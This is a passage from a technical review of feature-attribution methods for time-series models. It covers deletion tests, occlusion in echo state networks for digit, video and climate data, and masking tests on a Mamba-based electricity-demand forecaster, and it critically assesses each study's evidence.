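P_low is the probability of the predicted class after removing the lowest-scoring points first, and P_high is the probability after removing the same number of highest-scoring points. A good method should have a positive DS, since removing important points should lower the probability more.

For one classifier trained on sensor recordings from semiconductor wafer production, occlusion's DS was 0.329 when a local average replaced the removed points, 0.138 with zeros and −0.164 with random noise. The model and the attribution method were the same in all three tests, but the last result alone would suggest that occlusion's scores were worse than a random ranking.

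The class made an equally large difference. On FordA, a dataset with two classes, occlusion had an average DS of 0.205 for another classifier when zeros were the replacement values. Baer and colleagues penalize uneven results by subtracting half the difference between the two class averages, which lowered the score to −0.001. When the classes are the same size, the adjusted score equals the lower class average, so the 0.205 combined about 0.41 for one class with about zero for the other.

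They suggest that classifiers learn to associate certain values with certain classes. If a model treats a flat stretch as a sign of normal operation, replacing part of a normal recording with zeros will make the model more confident, no matter which points the analyst removes. Even a perfect attribution would then score low on the deletion test. A cancellation effect of zero in such a recording could have the same cause.

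Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared deletion tests with a known answer in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* They generated noisy series of 150 steps and added a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend at a random position. This pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0 in some datasets, and twice as long in others. They checked whether high scores fell on the pattern, then ran a deletion test on the same scores.

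The two checks often disagreed. Averaged over three attribution methods, the scores located the pattern better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but did better on the deletion test for class 0 in six. Correlations between the two measures were weak, ranging from −0.18 to 0.29. When one classifier had to distinguish strong sine waves from weak ones, occlusion located the strong waves much better, scoring 0.68 against 0.31 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet with zeros as replacements, occlusion's DS was 0.23 for the strong waves and 0.56 for the weak ones.

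The deletion test may have been right in some of these cases. The researchers point out that a model may use only part of a pattern, such as the edges of a raised level. The answer key is also doubtful for some classes. If one class has a long wave and the other a short one, the best evidence for the short wave may be the noise that follows it, which is marked as irrelevant in the key. Jang and colleagues raise a similar objection to artificial data, since a model doesn't have to rely on the points that generated the label.

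### Effects on later predictions

These experiments test whether the method locates the important inputs, and the arithmetic tasks also test the sign and size of the scores. All of them evaluate a single output per sequence, so they don't test whether the triangular table correctly shows how much an input moved one prediction and how much it moved a later one. Leung and colleagues' data with delayed labels come closer to testing this, but they test whether a method finds the decisive observation, not whether it gives the right effect at every lag.

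An extension of the addition task could test the whole table. A network could learn to output a running total in which each number counts half as much at every later step. Cancelling an input of 0.8 should then change the next four predictions by −0.8, −0.4, −0.2 and −0.1. Including zeros in the training inputs would prepare the network for cancelled inputs, and comparing it with a network trained without zeros would show how much of any error came from unfamiliar inputs.

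The subtraction task would also be worth running on an ESN. The networks in these experiments were LSTMs, GRUs, quasi-recurrent networks and convolutional classifiers. If occlusion fails on subtraction because it disturbs the gates, it might work better on an ESN, whose leaking rate doesn't depend on the input. But an ESN would still have to remember which number came first, and a zero input could disrupt that memory through the reservoir's nonlinear neurons. Free-running prediction would need its own test, because an error in one output becomes an error in the next input.

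## What the method has shown in trained models

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues tested cancellation on a handwritten-digit classifier and a video classifier. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories later adapted it to climate forecasts, and another team masked a quarter of the input to a model of electricity demand. The researchers knew the correct attributions in advance only for some artificial climate data. For the other data, they compared the results with what they expected the models to use.

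### Handwritten digits

The digit classifier was the four-reservoir deep ESN described earlier, which receives each image one pixel at a time, column by column. After training on 60,000 images, it classified 86% of 10,000 test images correctly. Convolutional networks do better on this task, but training and testing the ESN took less than five seconds on an ordinary processor.

The researchers cancelled single pixels and then square blobs of up to 8 × 8 pixels. The network receives a blob as separate runs of steps that start 28 steps apart, so it can respond to the cancelled blob as a single shape only if its hidden state links pixels across those intervals.

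The published maps show the effects for one image of an 8. Cancelling the centre did not raise the probability of 0, although Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had expected it to, reasoning that an 8 without its centre should look like a 0. They think that because of the way the network receives the image, the ESN learns patterns in the order of pixels within columns and can't learn shapes that it would recognise anywhere in the picture. For example, moving a digit down by one pixel makes every part of it arrive one step later.

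That limitation may not explain this result, because cancelling the centre doesn't move the rest of the digit. A network that had learned where the strokes of a 0 usually fall could still detect them.

The altered image may not look like a 0. People often write an 8 as one line that crosses itself in the middle. Blanking a square there removes the crossing and leaves an arch above a cup, with a gap on each side. Giving the same altered image to a convolutional classifier would show whether 0 was a reasonable answer.

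The network may also have lost information about the centre by the last step, because a pixel's trace would fade within a few columns if the reservoirs behave like linear ones. Reversing the column order would reveal this loss in the rest of the image, since the largest effects would move from the right side of the digit to the left. It wouldn't test the centre, which would still be about fourteen columns from the end.

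The map also can't show whether the network uses the black spaces inside the loops of the 8, because those pixels are already zero. It shows which strokes would most weaken the classification if removed. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues point out that this connects the method to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to change a model's output.

### The floor in a video

For video, the network received a whole frame at each step and had four reservoirs of 500 neurons. The researchers trained it on eight datasets of short clips of human actions and compared it with a network that combines convolution with an LSTM. Neither model was pre-trained.

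The ESN was more accurate on all eight collections. On UCF50, which contains 6,676 YouTube videos of 50 kinds of action, it reached 75% and the other network reached 63%. The ESN also had at most about 200,000 weights to train, compared with at least 305 million for the other network. However, its accuracy on two of the collections was only 25%, and the researchers acknowledge that pre-trained networks do much better.

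The researchers then computed cancellation effects for one UCF50 video. The floor was the important region throughout the video, although the colours of the blobs within it changed. Other videos of the same class had similar floors, so the researchers concluded that the dataset was biased and that the network had learned to recognise the action partly by the floor. If so, the network might fail on the same action filmed somewhere else, and no one could tell this from its 75% accuracy.

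This diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on one video and visual inspection of a few others. Brightness could produce a similar map. Cancelling a pixel turns it black, so a pale floor changes more than dark clothing, and a network that gave both the same weight would show larger effects for the floor. If the camera was still, the floor would also occupy the same part of every frame. Replacing pixels with their average brightness would help distinguish the two explanations. Measuring the network's accuracy on videos of the same actions on different floors would be a more direct test.

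The preprint doesn't compare its maps with those from another attribution method. It also doesn't calculate cancellation effects for its forecasting tasks, for which the researchers used potential memory and recurrence plots instead. A recurrence plot marks each pair of times t and t′ at which the reservoir was in nearly the same state:

R(t,t′) = 1 if ‖x(t) − x(t′)‖ < ε, and 0 otherwise

In the traffic data, the plot showed weekends as a regular pattern, with an especially large mark for a long weekend. This suggests that the reservoir's states follow the weekly cycle, but the plot doesn't show which past readings raised or lowered a forecast.

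### Volcanic aerosols and temperature

Goode, Ries and McClernon (2023) applied the method to forecasting in *Characterizing climate pathways using feature importance on echo state networks*. They cite the pixel absence effect and extend it to data that vary over space and time. They wanted to trace how a volcanic eruption changes atmospheric temperature, because some proposals for limiting climate change would imitate volcanoes by putting aerosols (tiny particles or droplets) into the stratosphere.

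Their ESN forecasts a map of temperatures from earlier maps of temperature and other variables. To keep the network small, they compress each map into a few principal components, which are patterns of variation across the whole map. They measure the importance of a variable as follows:

1. Forecast the map at time t + τ and calculate the root mean squared error (RMSE) against the true map.
2. Set all the components of one variable to zero at the b most recent steps, t, t − 1, …, t − b + 1.
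3. Forecast the same map again and recalculate the error.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.

Importance = RMSE with the block zeroed − RMSE with the original inputs

This measures the change in error, not the change in the prediction, so a positive value means the variable improved the forecast, whether it raised or lowered the predicted temperature. In a second version, the researchers shuffle the variable's components among themselves at each step of the block instead of zeroing them, and average over several shuffles.

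The first test used artificial data with 100 locations and 70 time steps. One input peaked at step 45 and affected the output, while the other peaked at step 20 and had no effect. Both versions of the method, zeroing and shuffling, correctly assigned importance to the first input around step 45, even with a lot of noise. But they sometimes also assigned importance to the irrelevant input around step 20. Shuffling made this error more often than zeroing, which made it least often with blocks of three steps.

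Zeroing larger blocks of steps also gave smoother and larger scores. Neighbouring steps contain much of the same information, so when only one is zeroed, the network can still get much of that information from the others.

Goode and colleagues suspect that correlations in the data caused the false importance, because shuffling or zeroing part of correlated data creates inputs unlike those in training. They expect zeroing to do this less than shuffling. Their way of shuffling may make the problem worse, because the first principal component varies most by construction, and swapping it with the fifth can give the fifth a value far outside its usual range.

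The network may also have used the irrelevant input. The researchers computed importance on the same 70 steps used for training. If the readout had picked up a chance relationship in those steps, removing the input would make the fit worse. The score would then accurately reflect the network's use of the input, but not the process that generated the data. Computing importance on new data from the same process would test this.

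### Mount Pinatubo and El Chichón

The real data were monthly maps for 1980 to 1995 from MERRA-2, a reanalysis that combines observations with a weather model. The ESN forecast stratospheric temperature one month ahead from earlier temperatures and aerosol optical depth, a measure of the amount of aerosol in the air column above each location. Five principal components represented each map of 1,152 locations.

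Goode and colleagues subtracted each location's average for the calendar month from its values, so zero meant a normal value for that place and time of year. This avoids replacing a winter value with an annual average.

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and released 18 to 19 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The stratosphere warmed by 2.5 to 3.5 °C. Zeroing and shuffling three-month blocks both showed a large rise in the importance of aerosols after the eruption, while the importance of past temperatures changed less.

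El Chichón in Mexico had released 7.5 million tonnes in 1982. Zeroing again showed a rise in the importance of aerosols that faded sooner than after Pinatubo. With shuffling, aerosols didn't appear particularly important after this eruption, and past temperatures peaked in importance instead. Since the warming effect of volcanic aerosols is well established, this favours zeroing, though only for one eruption. Goode and colleagues describe the results as evidence, but not proof, that the eruption affected temperature through aerosols.

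Even with a fixed weight, zeroing an input changes the forecast more when the input is larger, as in the earlier traffic example. The rise in aerosols' importance after an eruption therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network gave them more weight. The score shows when aerosols mattered to the forecast, but not whether the relationship between the two changed.

### Runs with and without the eruption

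There is only one real climate record of 1991, so an effect of the eruption is hard to distinguish from a chance fluctuation that year. Ries, Goode and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Using feature importance as an exploratory data analysis tool* by applying zeroed importance to climate models, which they could run several times from slightly different starting conditions, with or without the eruption. If importance rises by more than it varies between runs, and does not rise when the eruption is left out, the rise is unlikely to be chance.

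For a second kind of ensemble, they trained ten ESNs with different random weights on each dataset, averaged their forecasts and calculated importance from the average. This reduces the influence of any one random reservoir.

The simpler of the two climate models, HSW-V, has no seasons and no aerosols except those from a single injection on day 179. Its equations make aerosols warm the stratosphere and cool the air near the surface, so the researchers knew which relationship the method should find. The other model, E3SM, also simulates the oceans, land and sea ice. The team had five runs with the eruption from each model. They also had runs without the eruption, one from HSW-V and five from E3SM. Finally, they analysed MERRA-2 data for 1991 to 1998, which have no version without the eruption.

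| Data | Importance of aerosols for stratospheric temperature | Importance of aerosols for temperature near the surface | Without the eruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSW-V | Sharp rise, then slow decline | Smaller rise | Roughly flat |
| E3SM | Immediate rise, then decline | Immediate rise, then decline | No major trend |
| MERRA-2 | Clear rise | Less clear rise | – |

The agreement for aerosols is good evidence that the method can recover a strong, known relationship. In the HSW-V run without an eruption, aerosol depth was zero everywhere, so the researchers replaced it with random noise. The noise input's roughly flat importance therefore shows mainly that the network didn't rely on it.

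The importance scores look alike for the stratosphere and the surface, even though aerosols warm the stratosphere and cool the surface. Signed cancellation effects could distinguish the two cases. If the networks learned the correct relationships, zeroing the aerosol input would lower the forecast temperature for the stratosphere and raise it for the surface.

The variation between runs helped identify a misleading result. In E3SM, the importance of past surface temperatures rose around 1996, but this came largely from one of the five runs, in which temperatures had jumped. Ries and colleagues say more runs would be needed to tell whether the jump was an anomaly.

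Ries and colleagues also measured the error at each latitude. For stratospheric temperature in E3SM, aerosols were important between about 30° north and 20° south from July 1991 to November 1993. In MERRA-2, they were important mainly in two bands, from 10° to 30° on either side of the equator, and only until late summer 1992. The researchers suggest that such differences could show climate modellers where a model departs from observations. The differences could also come from the ESNs, since the team trained a separate set for each data source.

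### Checks on the climate results

Ries and colleagues repeated the E3SM analysis with eruptions of 0, 0.5 and 1.5 times the original size. Larger eruptions gave larger peaks in importance. They note that the score reflects both how strongly a variable is associated with temperature and how much the variable changes, so a network with a fixed weight for aerosols could produce the same pattern.

They also added a random noise variable, and its importance stayed close to zero. This is an easier test than the earlier simulation, because independent noise has no trend or pattern that could match the temperatures by chance, whereas the irrelevant input in the simulation rose and fell smoothly.

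The results for radiation were less clear. Aerosols affect temperature by scattering sunlight and absorbing heat radiation, yet the importance of long-wave radiation stayed roughly flat. In E3SM, short-wave radiation became slightly more important for surface temperatures after the eruption, but its importance stayed within the range of the runs without an eruption. The increase was clearer in MERRA-2.

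Redundancy among the variables may explain the low scores. When Ries and colleagues removed aerosol depth from the E3SM networks and retrained them, the importance of the other variables tended to rise. When they added two measures of sulphate aerosols with an even clearer volcanic signal, the importance of radiation fell slightly and that of past temperatures fell more. A network that receives aerosol depth may not need radiation to forecast well, even though radiation is part of the physical process. Goode and colleagues propose that future work zero several related variables together, which would measure their joint importance.

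Immediately after the eruption, long-wave radiation had negative scores at some latitudes in both E3SM and MERRA-2, meaning that including it made forecasts of stratospheric temperature worse. Ries and colleagues attribute this to a weak relationship with temperature and a lot of noise, and aren't concerned by short negative periods. That is reasonable, because a variable can improve forecasts on average and still make them worse in some months. They consider correlation between inputs an unsolved problem, and recommend comparing the method with others.

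### One day of electricity demand

In *Bi-Mamba-Load*, Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2026) used masking to test whether a model retained early inputs. They adapted Mamba, a state space model with input-dependent gates, to forecast electricity demand. In their main test, the model received 96 hourly readings from each of 321 customers and forecast the next 96 hours.

They added what they call a forget gate, which works differently from the one in an LSTM. If y is the output of the state space layer, x′ is the input after a short convolution and z is another transformation of the input, the block computes

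y′ = y ⊙ SiLU(z) + x′ ⊙ (1 − σ(z))

where SiLU(z) = z ⊙ σ(z). The second term lets part of the input bypass the state space layer, whereas an LSTM's gate scales old memory.

To test the effect of the gate, Zhu and colleagues masked the first of the four days of readings and measured the rise in mean squared error. They also used integrated gradients to calculate each day's share of the total attribution, which would be 25% if every day mattered equally.

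| Model | Rise in error | Original error | Error with first day masked | Attribution share of first day | Attribution share of last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Mamba | 7.1% | 0.154 | 0.165 | 17.8% | 34.2% |
| Mamba with forget gate | 10.1% | 0.149 | 0.164 | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Bidirectional Mamba | 9.5% | 0.147 | 0.161 | 22.7% | 28.5% |
| Bidirectional Mamba with forget gate | 12.5% | 0.144 | 0.162 | 28.6% | 26.8% |

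Masking and integrated gradients rank the four models in the same order by their use of the first day. They also agree on a second dataset, of readings from electricity transformers, where masking raised the one-directional model's error by 5.2% without the gate and 7.0% with it. The two measures could have disagreed, since masking removes a whole day and uses the true demand, while integrated gradients follows gradients and doesn't need the true demand.

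The gate's effect looks larger in percentages than in the errors themselves. With the first day masked, plain Mamba and Mamba with the gate have almost the same error, 0.165 and 0.164. The gated model's error rises more because it starts lower, as one would expect if the gate improved forecasts by making better use of the first day. But the two rises differ by only 0.004.

It is also unclear whether the figures are measurements. The original errors repeat those in another table in the paper, which the text describes as "demonstration values", although the caption describes them as averages over five runs. The agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence until someone reproduces it.

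Zhu and colleagues don't state what replaced the masked readings. This matters more than usual because the model rescales each 96-hour window by its own mean and standard deviation. Inserting zeros before this step would also change the scaled values of the other three days, while inserting them afterwards would set the first day to the window's average.

Even reliable figures wouldn't show that the gate improved the model's memory. The final layer receives the outputs from all positions in the window, so information about the first day can reach the forecast without passing through the hidden state at later steps. The gate may strengthen this direct route. The test also can't show how much the model would use the first day if the others were missing, because masking leaves three later days in place and electricity demand usually follows a daily cycle.

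### Relevance and gradients in echo state networks

Layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient methods can also attribute an ESN's predictions to its inputs. Goode and colleagues cite a climate study that applied relevance propagation to an ESN. Relevance propagation should be simpler for an ESN than for an LSTM, because a standard ESN has no gates that multiply one signal by another. At each reservoir neuron, it could divide the relevance between the new value and the part of the old state that the leak preserves, then continue backwards to earlier inputs.

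Gradients are available too, even though training an ESN doesn't require them. Software can differentiate through the fixed reservoir just as it can through a trained recurrent network.

Because gradient × input and cancellation give attributions of the same size in a linear ESN, comparing them in a trained tanh reservoir would show how much the nonlinearity changes the attributions. If the two methods agreed, an analyst could use gradients for long sequences, since they take less compute. Where they differed greatly, changing an input slightly would have a different effect from removing it completely, and those inputs would be worth rerunning with several replacement values.
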